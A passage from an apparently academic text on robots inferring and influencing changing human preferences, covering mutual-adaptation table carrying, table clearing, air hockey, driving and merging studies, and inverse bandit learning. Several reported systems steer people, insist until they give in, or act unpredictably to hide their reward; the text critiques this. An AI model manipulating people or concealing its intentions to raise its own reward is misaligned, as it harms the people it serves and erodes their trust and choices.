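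Sheng and colleagues ran a small test with a simulated traveller that can give up on its goal. The traveller heads for one corner of a grid and keeps a hidden count of the barriers it has hit. With each barrier, the chance that it abandons this goal and turns towards the opposite corner rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. Their model tracked the growing frustration and recovered the values behind the second phase better than a method with no memory, with an average error of 5.6 against 6.1. As with the tea robot, allowing for changes also had a drawback. An ordinary method with a single reward did slightly better than either on the original goal, with an error of 2.1 against 2.4 and 2.5.

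The test doesn't show whether someone who gives up has stopped wanting to reach the corner. The simulated traveller switches from one rule to another, but a person who behaved the same way might want to reach the corner as much as ever and have concluded that she couldn't. Šošić and colleagues make the general point that if a rational person who understands her surroundings acts differently in what looks like the same situation, either her reward has changed or her decision depends on something missing from the robot's description of the situation. If the missing item is known, such as the weather for someone who wants tea only on cold days, one can add it to the state.

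In the mouse experiment, for example, the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. Its reward appears to switch between water and exploration. Once the description includes the time since the last drink, a constant desire for water could explain at least some of the switching, though real changes in thirst would produce a similar pattern.

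Rates of change give the robot some guidance. Suppose her subgoal changes about once in ten steps, while her taste in drinks has a 1% chance of changing each day, and she takes a thousand steps a day. Then each step is about 10,000 times as likely to bring a new subgoal as a new taste, so a single abandoned cup of tea should hardly affect the robot's view of what she likes. But when she does stop liking tea, the robot will also attribute the abandoned cup to an interruption. It would need a further test to tell the two apart, and until then it may well buy the milk for tea she no longer likes.

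## Humans who adapt to the robot

A person may also change her behavior because of the robot. Suppose a woman and a robot are carrying a table out of a room, and the table gets stuck because they try to turn it in opposite directions. If she gives in, a robot that treats her actions as evidence of her reward will infer that she prefers the robot's direction, although she may only have wanted to get the table through the door. Researchers who study human-robot teams have modelled this kind of change, partly so that robots can cause it deliberately.

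### Modes and adaptability

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced the bounded-memory adaptation model in a 2016 conference paper, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa published a longer version with more experiments, *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, in 2017.

The model describes behaviour in terms of modes, which are complete ways of doing the task that cover what both partners do in every situation. The table task has two modes. The partners can turn the table clockwise, which leaves the robot facing the door, or anticlockwise, which leaves the robot with its back to the door. The robot's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only in the first case, so the designers gave that ending the higher reward.

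At each step the woman follows one mode and sees which mode the robot follows. People in a fast-moving task have little time to think, so the model gives her a short memory. She judges the robot's mode by what it did most often in the last $k$ steps. If its mode differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α, her adaptability, and otherwise carries on as before. Someone with α = 0 never gives in, and someone with α = 1 gives in at the first conflict. If the robot keeps insisting, the chance that she has switched after $n$ conflicts is

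$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

With an adaptability of 0.3, that comes to $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$ after three conflicts.

The length of the memory, $k$, mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set $k$ to 1, and in 23% of cases the two partners got stuck like pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The person switched to the robot's mode just as the robot switched to hers, and then she went back to her own. Because the robot had just tried that mode, it took her return as a sign that she was adaptable, when she was being stubborn. With $k = 3$, the robot interpreted the same moves correctly.

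### When to insist and when to give way

The robot does not know the adaptability of someone new, so it has to estimate it while the two of them work. Each refusal multiplies the probability of each possible α by 1 − α, and a switch multiplies it by α. Suppose the robot thinks that values of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely. After one refusal, the probability of the low value is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

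and after two it is 0.90.

Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on how much it could gain. Suppose its way of carrying the table is worth 10, hers is worth 8, and the delay each time it insists subtracts 0.4.

| Refusals so far | Probability that α is 0.1 | Chance that she switches next | Average gain from insisting once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
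| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08 |

The robot should insist twice and give way after the second refusal. Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because every refusal lowers the chance that the next attempt will work.

A robot that was certain her adaptability was 0.3 would never give way, because each attempt would gain it 0.2 on average, however often she had already refused. The robot in the table gives way only because it is unsure how adaptable she is and learns from her refusals.

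The published model involves the same trade-off, but uses a discount factor instead of a penalty for each attempt. It is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the robot sees part of the state (the table's position and the recent modes) and has to infer the rest (α, which takes one of five values between 0 and 1). The problem has 3,670 states, few enough for standard software to find a good policy. Under that policy, the robot starts by turning the table in its own preferred direction and gives in once it is fairly sure that the woman won't. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a longer task, the robot might deliberately disagree with her when doing so does little harm, even if she is doing exactly the right thing, to find out how adaptable she is.

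### The table-carrying experiments

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of a robot called HERB. Each person first chose one of the two endings, and the researchers kept only those who chose the one with the lower reward. To make that choice more likely, they told people that the table started out turned slightly in that direction. Each participant then worked with one of three robots:

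- The fixed robot always turned the table its own way, so everybody had to give in to finish.
- The cross-trained robot swapped roles with the participant for a round, learned her way of doing the task from that, and then carried the table with her again.
- The mutually adaptive robot used the model.

With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained. The two groups had 46 people in total, so the difference was seven people, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely statistically significant, and as no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one. They were no more satisfied with it than with the fixed robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017)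 reports the same pattern of better performance and similar trust in tasks where people pass a robot in a corridor or share control of one.

The preferences in this experiment were weak. People chose which way to move the table out of the room based on how it was already turned, and they earned the same 50 cents regardless. We shouldn't expect them to give up something they cared about so easily.

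In a second experiment, 43 people did the task several times. Halfway through, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability, so the robot tried again to persuade those who had refused. All 20 people who had given in during the first half kept doing the task the robot's way. Of the 23 who had refused, only three changed their minds, although they now trusted the robot more than they had at the start. People who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were the most likely to give in. So when somebody switches, we may learn how she rates her own judgement against the robot's, but little about which way she prefers.

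In a third experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to get past the robot in a corridor. 79% of those who had held out over the table also held out in the corridor, compared with half of those who had given in. Many of the first group explained that they had seen the robot back down once and expected it to do so again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

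That is a problem for the model, which treats adaptability as a fixed number for each person, much as the assistance game treats θ. These participants had learned from the robot's behaviour that refusing worked. If a robot gives way once, its partner may therefore be less adaptable the next time.

### A human who knows only part of the payoff

People can also change their behavior without copying the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who learns what the robot can and can't do and adjusts their actions accordingly.

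She and the robot clear a table together over several rounds, and the payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins. She can put away two cups, move a bin that is in the robot's way, and empty a bottle of water. The robot can stand idle, pick up the nearest bottle, or pick up both bottles. Its limits are unknown to her. If she leaves the bin where it is, the robot will knock another bin off the table, and if the far bottle is full, it is too heavy for the robot's motors. The payoffs are:

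| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot chooses a row, and she responds with the action she thinks is best in that row. At first she knows of no reason to do more than clear the cups. Each time the robot chooses a row, she learns the true payoffs in that row with probability α and otherwise learns nothing. (Here α is a chance of learning, not adaptability, although the paper uses the same letter.) The robot knows the whole payoff table from the beginning.

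If the robot can tell whether she has learned, for instance by asking her, the best policy has a simple form:

1. If she already knows at least one row, play the best row she knows until the end.
2. If she knows none, work out for each row $k$ the quantity below, and play the row where it is highest.

$$C_k + \alpha\, U_{t+1}(\text{she knows row } k) + (1-\alpha)\, U_{t+1}(\text{she knows nothing})$$

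Here $C_k$ is the payoff from row $k$ while she hasn't yet learned it, and $U_{t+1}$ is the expected total from the remaining rounds. The first rule can ignore any better row that she hasn't learned, because if that row were worth teaching now, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained in which to use it. The robot therefore doesn't have to consider every order in which she might learn the rows, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows times the number of rounds. If the robot can't tell whether she has learned, each row can be unlearned, learned or in doubt, so $m$ rows give $3^m$ states and the computation grows exponentially.

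With α = 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Robot's next action | Payoff at once | Total with three rounds left | Total with two rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Pick up the nearest bottle | 1 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

With three rounds to go, the robot should reach for both bottles and fail, because she will probably see why and empty the far one next time. With two rounds to go, there is too little time left to recover the loss, and it should stand still. (The algorithm as printed counts one round too few once she has learned a row, and would leave the robot idle even with three.)

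Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one designed on the assumption that people would learn the entire table from any single failure. The second robot began with the nearest bottle, which carried a smaller penalty, and then reached for both. Sixty people each played three rounds. The robot designed for people who learn one row at a time scored 52% more when the experimenter asked people what they had learned, and 42% more when the experimenter did not ask. Six out of ten people who worked with the second robot saw it knock over the bin but did not guess that it would also struggle with a full bottle. People learned a little more slowly than the model predicted. After one failure, 73% emptied the bottle, compared with a predicted 90%, though everyone did so by the third round. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage shrank over more rounds because people eventually learned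 everything anyway.

### Learning how a person's strategy changes

In both models, the designers wrote down in advance how people change. Later work tries to learn that from data. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, suppose that the other player has a hidden strategy $z$, which stays the same during one encounter and may change before the next:

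$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is everything the robot did and experienced in encounter $i$. One neural network uses this record to predict the other player's next strategy. A second network uses the prediction to choose actions that maximize the robot's total reward over many encounters. If some of the other player's strategies lead to more reward than others, the second network learns to steer the player towards them, even though its designers didn't specify this as a goal.

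They tested this on air hockey, with one robot shooting and another blocking. The shooter always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. Over the last hundred rounds, a standard learning method blocked 44% of shots, while their method blocked 91%. When they added a bonus for blocks on the left, their robot manipulated the shooter into aiming left 41% of the time, compared with about a third of the time against a version that ignored future rounds.

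They tested the version that doesn't steer against only one human, an expert, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the standard method. The steering version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, and it missed too often when a person's shot was slightly off. In a follow-up, *RILI* (2022), a robot arm that passed people blocks for a tower learned to steer them within 35 rounds. But the experimenters had encouraged participants to change their strategy according to set patterns, so the study is weak evidence about how people change when left to themselves.

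*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes the person's thinking in more detail. She has an internal model $\theta_H$, which may represent her idea of how the robot moves, her goal or her preferences. This model changes with what she sees and does, according to a rule that a neural network learns from recordings of people who are still learning. The robot uses this rule to plan, and scores its plans using $\theta^*$, the value its designers have specified as correct.

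In one simulation, a person guides a robot arm to put an object into one of three trays and doesn't notice that only one of them has room. The robot detects this and pushes hard towards that tray early on, until she changes her mind. A robot that models her goal as fixed pushes less and ends up doing what she commands. Tian and colleagues remark in a footnote that her reward could be viewed as constant, with only her subgoal changing, but that a robot will often fail to represent the difference. That seems right for the tray, since she presumably wanted one with room all along. But if she had picked a tray because she liked it and the designers had got $\theta^*$ wrong, the equations would be the same and the robot would push just as hard.

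Their experiment with real people covered only how the arm moves. Ten participants steered a robot arm that drifted to one side, with or without a robot teacher that exaggerated the drift at first to make it obvious. With the teacher, people's commands came significantly closer to the best ones, but they did not notice any improvement in their control or understanding of the arm. Each trial lasted about a minute, which may be too short to feel a difference. So far there is some evidence that a robot can use such a model to teach people a physical fact, but the evidence that it can change their goals comes from simulated humans.

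### Influence that wears off

People also adapt to being influenced. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found that a common method for getting drivers to yield became less effective the more often people encountered it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) give the details in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. In 36 encounters, 45 people chose online whether to yield to a self-driving car, and another ten drove a simulated car beside it. The self-driving car predicted that a driver would brake whenever it cut in, and at first drivers did. By the end, the online group passed the car more often and the drivers got further along the road.

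To keep its influence, the robot in their framework also tracks how the person revises her strategy. In the simplest version, a drone had to cross the path of people who were carrying blocks across a room. It added a bonus to its own reward $r_R$ for keeping them unsure what it wanted:

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1}) + \sum_{s} r_R(s)$$

Here φ is the person's belief about the drone's reward, $\mathcal{H}$ measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ sets the size of the bonus. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent much less time backing off than a predictable drone did. This drone chooses actions that make its reward harder for the woman to infer, whereas in an assistance game she chooses actions that help the robot infer hers.

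In a further study, 20 people drove beside self-driving cars for 180 short trials each. The car that used the full framework slowed them down more than two simpler ones did. They also found it less predictable and felt that they had to change their own driving more. Its influence did not help the drivers, who scored points for moving forward while the car scored points for holding them back. Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence requires the person's behaviour to change and the robot's reward to rise, but does not mention the person's reward.

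Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured how much this reduces trust. Thirty people drove in a simulator while a self-driving car merged into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. One controller behaved transparently and tended to yield, another kept people guessing, and the third switched between the two. It kept people guessing only when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

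| Median rating out of 7 | Transparent | Alternating | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers took more and more advantage of the transparent car over the rounds, just as people in the corridor had waited for HERB to move. The other two cars held them back about equally well, so alternating recovered some of the lost trust with no obvious disadvantage to the car. But people still trusted the alternating car much less than the predictable one. Mun and colleagues also report that, in simulation, an assertive but predictable car did no better than one that yielded. That result depends heavily on their simulated drivers, which they had programmed to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure.

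### Who knows the payoff

Unlike the original assistance game, all these models let the human change. They differ from it even more in their assumptions about who knows what is worth doing.

| Model | What changes in the human | Who knows the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The original assistance game | Nothing about her reward or her knowledge of it | She does, and the robot infers it |
| Table carrying, Nikolaidis and colleagues | The mode she follows | The robot, from its designers |
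| Table clearing, Nikolaidis and colleagues | How much of the payoff table she knows | The robot knows all of it, and she learns it row by row |
| Air hockey, Xie and colleagues | Her strategy from one encounter to the next | The robot sees its own reward, and hers is not in the model |
| Trays and robot arms, Tian and colleagues | Her goal, or her idea of how the arm moves | The robot, from its designers |
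| Driving, Sagheb and colleagues | Her strategy and how she revises it | Each knows its own, and the car assumes that hers is the score on her screen |
| Merging, Mun and colleagues | Her view of how readily the car yields | The car knows its own costs and estimates how she weighs progress against safety |

When designers give the robot the payoff, they reverse the value-learning problem, as Nikolaidis and colleagues point out when they compare their game with the assistance game. These models still assume that the payoff is fixed. They drop the assumption that the human knows the payoff, but only by assuming that the robot knows it. The robot therefore can't use the model to learn what the human wants. When she refuses to turn the table its way, it revises its estimate of her adaptability but not the payoff, which it treats as known.

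A payoff table mixes facts about what will happen with judgements of how good that would be, and a robot is often much better placed to know the facts than to make the judgements. In the table-clearing study, the experimenters told participants that the aim was to get as many objects as possible into the bins, so the participants knew the reward but lacked information about the robot's motors. A robot that reveals its limits to someone who shares its aim is being a good teammate. The table-carrying robot also has information that its human partner lacks, because it knows where its sensor points. But its designers made a judgement as well, deciding that the better view outweighed any objection she might have to it.

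### Compliance and preference

Suppose she has a bad back. If the two carriers face each other, the robot's way makes her walk backwards, which hurts. Her way is still worth 8 to her, but the robot's way is now worth 7 instead of 10. Each time the robot persuades her to do it its way, it records a gain of 2 while she loses 1. As the robot gets better at persuading people, it serves her worse, but its performance would appear to improve in an experiment that measured it by the designers' reward.

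Her behaviour afterwards may then mislead any system that learns from it. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that she prefers its way, and assumes that people mistakenly choose the way they like less one time in ten. Seeing her use the robot's way would normally raise the odds to 9 to 1. But if the robot has just insisted through three conflicts, a woman with an adaptability of 0.3 has a 0.657 probability of using the robot's way even if she prefers her own. Her compliance should therefore raise the odds only to about 1.5 to 1. Seeing her comply again adds very little evidence, since people who gave in once over the table kept doing so.

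A refusal under pressure is much stronger evidence. A woman who preferred the robot's way would mistakenly refuse three times in a row only 0.1% of the time, while one who preferred her own way would refuse three times in a row 34% of the time. Three refusals should therefore leave the robot with odds of 343 to 1 that she prefers her own way. The bounded-memory model discards this evidence because it treats refusals only as a sign of stubbornness.

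Deferring to her first choice isn't a good answer either. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over repeated sessions and could let it handle some interactions with passers-by. Their early behavior did not always match their later preferences, and they often revised their first opinions as they gained experience. A robot that kept following their habits from the first session would have served some of them badly. The people who emptied the bottle also benefited from changing what they did.

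The robot could instead treat her refusal as a possible sign that she knows something. Go back to the robot that insisted twice, and suppose that the woman with an adaptability of 0.1 is the one with the bad back, while the woman with an adaptability of 0.7 has no particular reason for her choice. Insisting once is still worthwhile, with an average gain of

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1 \;-\; 0.4 = 0.25$$

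After one refusal, the same calculation gives −0.125, so the robot should stop there. It could also ask her why she refused. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested combining guidance with learning the person's reward, as cross-training does, but left it for future work. Even a robot that did both would need her to know that walking backwards hurts. If she has never carried a table that way, she may find out only by trying it and feeling a twinge, which the robot can't feel.

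## Inferring the reward of someone who is still learning it

A woman who has never carried a table backwards may have a fixed reward that she can discover only by acting. The standard model of this situation is the bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and has to learn their average rewards by trying them. The options are called arms, after the levers on slot machines.

In the kitchen, each drink is an arm. Drink $k$ has an average reward $\mu_k$ that never changes, though a single cup may turn out better or worse than that. Each morning $t$ she picks a drink $a_t$ and finds out how much she enjoys it. Her regret after $T$ mornings is the reward she has lost compared with someone who poured the best drink, worth $\mu^*$ on average, from the start:

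$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Suppose a robot sees what she pours but not how much she enjoys it, and never interferes. Its task is to work out the average rewards from her choices alone, which Chan and colleagues call the inverse bandit problem.

### Why the order of her choices matters

Take two drinks, let every cup be either good or bad, and suppose she follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. After a good cup she has the same drink the next day, and after a bad one she switches. A robot that knows her rule can tell how every cup but the last turned out. If it starts out treating every chance of a good cup between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it reaches these conclusions:

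| She pours | What the robot works out | Its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, tea, coffee, coffee, coffee | Tea was good once and bad once, coffee was good twice | 80% that coffee is better |
| Coffee, coffee, coffee, tea, tea | Coffee was good twice and bad once, tea was good once | 60% that tea is better |

The robot that assumes she knows her favourite and picks it 90% of the time sees three coffees and two teas in both cases. Both times, it gives coffee a 90% chance of being her favourite. That is overconfident in the first case, and in the second the robot should favour tea.

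Chan and colleagues measured this kind of error with simulated learners choosing among four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They scored the robot by the log of the probability density its belief gave to the true set of four probabilities after five choices. The robot's prior treated all sets as equally likely and scores 0, so a robot with a negative score would have done better to ignore the learner.

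| How the learner chooses | Robot with the right model of her learning | Robot that assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| The best arm so far, with an occasional random choice | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Each arm as often as she thinks it likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| The arm with the highest optimistic estimate, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
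| A near-optimal plan for exploring (the Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The wrong model did worse than the right one for every learner, and worse than the prior for three of the five. (The paper's text mentions only two of the three.) A score of −0.30 means that the true rewards ended up with about 74% of the density they had before the robot saw any choices. Even with the right model, the robot learned almost nothing from five choices by the third and fourth learners, probably because so much of their early behaviour is random. By contrast, five choices by someone who knew her reward scored 1.55. All of these choices came from computer strategies, and the right model matched each strategy exactly, which would never happen with a person.

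### Two kinds of learner and three kinds of error

Five choices are very few. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a watching robot can guarantee in the long run. One of their examples is a system that recommends films to someone who is still trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that she likes thrillers best. In each round the robot produces an estimate $R_t$ of her true reward function $R^*$, using only her earlier choices. They consider two assumptions about her:

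- A no-regret learner keeps her total regret below some $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$, so her average loss per round falls to zero. Nothing else is assumed about how she learns.
- A Boltzmann learner chooses by Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β, but uses her own current estimate $\hat R_t$ in place of her true reward. Her estimates improve, so that their errors, added up over $T$ rounds, also grow more slowly than $T$.

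There are also three ways to score the robot. The most lenient, best-response distance, is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under $R_t$. A stricter one uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the choice probabilities that Boltzmann rationality predicts from $R_t$ are from those it predicts from $R^*$. The strictest is the largest error in the reward of any option. The robot succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

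| | Best action | Choice probabilities | Sizes of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No-regret learner** | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| **Boltzmann learner** | Conjectured rate, unproved | Conjectured rate, unproved | Possible |

The pattern is the same whether she faces the same choice every time or her actions change the situation she faces next.

### Copying her last choice

The positive result for no-regret learners has a very short proof. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first round the robot guesses some action $b$ at random. In every later round it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did last and 0 to everything else, so the best action under its estimate is $a_{t-1}$. If $a^*$ is her truly best action, the total loss is

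$$\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(b)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_{t-1})\big) \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \;\le\; 1 + f(T)$$

The loss on the first guess is at most 1. The remaining terms are her own losses, delayed by one round, which by assumption sum to at most $f(T)$.

So if she loses at most 50 over a thousand mornings, the robot loses at most 51. It repeats each of her mistakes the day after she makes it. It can't tell whether yesterday's coffee was a favourite or an experiment, and it can never find a better coffee before she does. The guarantee depends entirely on her learning well.

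### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose tea is worth 1 to her and coffee is worth either 0 or 0.9. She pours tea on the first morning and never tries anything else. Her regret is zero in both cases, so she counts as a no-regret learner, and the robot sees the same behavior either way. If it guesses that coffee is worth $x$, its error is $|x|$ in one case and $|0.9 - x|$ in the other. These errors sum to at least 0.9, so in at least one of the two cases its total error over $T$ rounds is at least $0.45\,T$, however long it watches.

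The choice probabilities can't be recovered either. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 2.2, she would pick tea 90% of the time if coffee is worth 0, but only 55% of the time if it is worth 0.9.

A woman who never tries coffee is hardly learning, but even one who explores may not reveal how much she likes it. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a learner who picks at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then commits to whatever did best. Over a thousand mornings, she would experiment for a hundred and then settle on tea. If tea is worth 1, experimenting lowers her total reward by about 50 when coffee is worth 0 and by about 5 when it is worth 0.9. If every cup of a drink is equally good, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, a woman who values coffee at 0 and one who values it at 0.9 choose the same drinks with the same probabilities.

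Knowing that tea is the best choice for her tells the robot what to do only while tea is available and no more trouble to get than the other options. Suppose the tea runs out, and going to the shop for more would reduce her reward by half a unit, say because dinner will be late. If coffee is worth 0 to her, the robot should go, but if coffee is worth 0.9, it should make coffee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that identifying the best action may not be very useful in practice, and say that one may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

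An observer who already knows something about the reward can avoid the impossibility. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer what advertisers are willing to pay in online auctions, assuming only that the advertisers are no-regret learners. Because the auction's rules are known, the observer can work out what other bids would have won and cost, and the only unknown is how much a click is worth to the bidder. In the coffee example, the observer has no such rules.

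### Learners who keep making mistakes

A Boltzmann learner is more revealing because she never quite stops picking the worse drinks, and how often she picks them depends on how much worse she thinks they are. The robot can use what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the averaging strategy. It works out the share $p_t(a)$ of her past choices that went to each option, and finds the rewards that would produce those shares:

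$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{|A|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of options and σ is the sum of all their rewards. The sum has to be fixed by convention because adding the same amount to every reward would not change her choices.

With two drinks, the estimated reward gap between tea and coffee is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(p_{\text{tea}}/p_{\text{coffee}})$. If β is 2.2, the gap is 1.0 for a woman who pours tea on 900 of 1,000 mornings and 0.1 for one who pours it on 555. The robot can therefore distinguish the two women it couldn't tell apart before.

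The robot gives her early choices as much weight as her later ones. Suppose that for the first hundred mornings she thinks the drinks are equally good, and then she realises that tea is better by 1. The robot's estimate of the gap is 0.39 after 200 mornings, 0.83 after a thousand and 0.98 after ten thousand. A robot that ignored her learning and fitted a fixed Boltzmann model to all her choices would produce the same estimates. So for this kind of learner, ignoring the learning delays the right answer but doesn't prevent it.

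Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the robot's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound covers only the error after she has tried every option, and it grows in inverse proportion to the probability of her least likely option. The robot must also know β. If it assumes β is 4.4 when the true value is 2.2, it infers every gap between rewards to be half its true size.

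I find the assumption about her harder to accept than the mathematics. With β fixed at 2.2, she keeps drinking coffee one morning in ten for the rest of her life, even after she has learned that she prefers tea, and loses 0.1 a morning on average. Her regret therefore grows in proportion to time, so she isn't a no-regret learner. The robot learns how much she dislikes coffee only because she keeps pouring it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise rather than a way of exploring. They leave more realistic learners, and rewards that vary from cup to cup, for later work.

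They make two conjectures about the other measures for Boltzmann learners. They expect that some algorithm can keep the total KL divergence down to the order of $\beta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$ when she faces the same choice every time, and to $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions when she doesn't. They also show that an algorithm with a small KL divergence would find her best action. If every reward estimate is within $e$ of the truth, then acting on the estimates loses at most $2e$, and the KL divergence is at most $2\beta e$. The averaging strategy therefore already drives both the loss and the KL divergence per round towards zero, at least where she faces a single repeated choice. But nobody has proved the faster rate, which wouldn't get worse when some option is very unlikely.

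### Reading the gap from when she stops trying

In 1998 Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo and colleagues show that this can work, even for a learner with low regret, if the observer knows the learner's method.

One such method is successive elimination. She tries the remaining drinks in turn, and drops one when its average falls behind the leader's by more than $2C$, where

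$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

and $n$ is the number of times she has tried each. The margin shrinks as she gains experience, so a drink that is much worse goes early and one that is slightly worse goes late. When she pours her last coffee, the robot computes $2C$ and takes that as the gap. Over a thousand mornings, dropping coffee after about 55 cups of each drink means a gap of 1, and dropping it after 221 means 0.5. If coffee is worth 0.9, she will still be alternating at the end, and the robot will know that the gap is probably below 0.33.

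Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any learner and any method of inference. If the learner tries a worse option $n$ times on average, there are cases where the robot's error in estimating that option's reward is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. A person who sensibly gives up on bad options quickly therefore gives the robot little evidence about them. Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data, including a search for the best way to charge a battery. In such a search the experimenters choose the algorithm, so an observer can know it. People's methods are much harder to find out. Still, a robot that knew the general form of a person's rule but not the size of her margins could infer that one drink was twice as far behind the best as another.

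Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, had earlier applied the idea to tasks with many states. They imagine someone watching a friend learn an unfamiliar board game without knowing the rules. The friend's policy improves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and they assume that she improves it by the Boltzmann formula, using the correct values of her actions under $\pi_1$. In that case the observer can work backwards from the two policies to a reward:

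$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\big]\Big)$$

The logarithm recovers how she valued each action, and the second term removes the part of that value that comes from later steps. The result may differ from her true reward, but only in ways that don't change the best policy. If her choices have no later consequences, γ is 0 and the formula reduces to the logarithm in the averaging strategy.

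In a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while an observer trained on the inferred reward reached the maximum of 5.68. Jacq and colleagues then tested simulated robots that were learning to move, scaling the scores so that the learner's last observed score was 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first attempt. The hopper kept falling over early in training, so the observer may have inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded.

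People also spend a lot of time in states they are trying to leave, so that mistake would be easy to make with them. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the correct value of everything she currently does, but someone who has had only two cups of coffee doesn't yet know the value of drinking it. Later versions assume a different learning rule, but they still need one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that she adjusts her policy in the direction that improves it fastest, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also requires the observer to know the size of her steps.

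### What she believed at the time

Her true reward affects her choice of a fifth cup only through what she learned from the first four. The choice is direct evidence of what she believed that morning, but it is evidence of what she likes only to the extent that her beliefs had come to match her true reward. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) aim to infer the beliefs themselves. They study learners who randomise roughly as Thompson sampling does, so each choice depends on both the learner's estimates of the average rewards and her uncertainty about them.

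In one version of their rule, if she is equally unsure about two drinks and picks tea with probability 0.9, she believes tea is better by 2.56σ, where σ is the standard deviation of her beliefs. The same probability implies a believed gap of 1.28 early on, when σ might be 0.5, but only 0.26 later, when σ has fallen to 0.1. The robot can calculate σ from the number of times she has tried each drink, if it knows how unsure she was at first and how much drinks vary from cup to cup.

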